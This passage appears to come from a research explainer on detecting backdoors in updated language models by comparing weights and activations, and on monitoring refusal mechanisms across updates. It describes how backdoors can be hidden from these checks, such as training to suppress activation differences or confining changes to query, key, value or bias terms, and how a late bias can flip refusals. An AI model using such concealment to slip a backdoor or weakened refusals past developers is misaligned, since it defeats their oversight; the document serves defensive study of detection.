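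In half the cases, training had penalised the model for behaving differently from the original on prompts without the trigger. Activation differences revealed much less in those cases, as did *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares the two models' logits on unrelated text. The weight comparison remained almost as effective. But Petrowitsch and colleagues also found ways to hide a backdoor from the weight comparison, and no method worked against every kind of concealment.

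Their control models are especially useful for identifying false alarms. For each backdoor, they trained another model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two apparent discoveries, a set of refusal words in the LoRA backdoor and a high ranking for the trigger itself, also appeared in the controls. Both came from the training prompts and were not signs of a backdoor.

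The main gap for restricted updates is that this comparison covers only the matrices that write to the residual stream. If an update changes only the query, key and value matrices, or only bias terms, the difference is zero. A developer can read an output bias directly, but must use one of the other methods to study changes to queries and keys.

### Checking whether refusal survives

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests using interpretability to check whether the mechanisms behind refusal still work after each update. If a developer knew which 50 features produce refusals, they could check those 50 each time instead of sampling from an unlimited set of prompts. The Initiative also argues that a mechanism might decay while the model still passes most tests, so checking it could give an early warning.

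The developer would first need a complete list of the mechanisms. Minder and colleagues found several refusal latents in Gemma's chat version, each with different triggers. One responded to requests for harmful instructions, while another responded to hostile remarks about a nationality but not at all to a question about building a bomb. A developer who checked only one could miss the loss of the other. The dictionary also failed to capture a large part of the chat model's behaviour, which may include further mechanisms.

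The developer would also need to test a feature's effect in the updated model, as well as its strength, because the update may change what happens downstream. Suppose a refusal feature puts the logit for "Sorry" 3 above the logit for "Sure", and an update adds a bias after the last layer that raises "Sure" by 4. The feature is as strong as before, but "Sure" is now ahead by 1. A feature may also seem to vanish because the update has rotated its direction, even though the later layers have adapted and the model still refuses.

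Finally, they would need to know how much weakening matters. If the logit for "Sorry" is 6 higher than the logit for "Sure", the model starts with "Sorry" 99.8% of the time. That falls to 98.2% with a lead of 4 and 88% with a lead of 2. The lead can shrink by a third before the refusal rate changes much, which is the best argument for early warning. But the developer can read this lead from the logits without interpretability. An internal check gives an earlier warning only if the mechanism weakens before the lead shrinks.

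There is some evidence that training alters these mechanisms. In models with emergent misalignment, Kassem and colleagues found a latent that controlled refusals. Adding it made the models refuse harmless questions, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. But these models were already misbehaving, so the result does not show that the internal change came first. The backdoor experiments come closer to showing this, because examining the weights revealed a behaviour that ordinary prompts did not. But the models had already fully learned that behaviour and needed only the trigger to produce it.

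These studies all compare pairs of models rather than following a refusal mechanism through a series of updates. The Oxford post said in January 2026 that mature methods for such tracking did not exist. It argues that tracking could give early warning but reports no experiment. One could test this by saving many versions of a model during an update that gradually weakens refusals, then measuring the refusal latents, the logits and the refusal rate in each. Repeating the measurements on versions from harmless updates would show how often the latents change without any loss of refusals.

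### Leads for testing or evidence in their own right

The best reason to treat internal findings only as leads is that their false-alarm rates for harmless updates are mostly unknown, while following up a lead takes little time. For example, the reading of "To" led directly to the test of adding that word to prompts. If a reading mentions medicine after an update to a coding assistant, the developer can spend an hour testing the model on medical prompts.

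The best reason to count internal comparisons as evidence is that testing with prompts is very unlikely to find a rare trigger, while comparing weights does not depend on choosing the right prompt. Some findings are also more than suggestive. The effect of a bias after the last layer follows almost directly from the output matrix, and a latent that switches refusals on and off in the updated model demonstrably affects that model's behaviour.

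Such a finding should be enough to delay a release, even if the model has passed every behavioural test. An internal comparison that finds nothing should not replace any of those tests, because each method has missed real changes.
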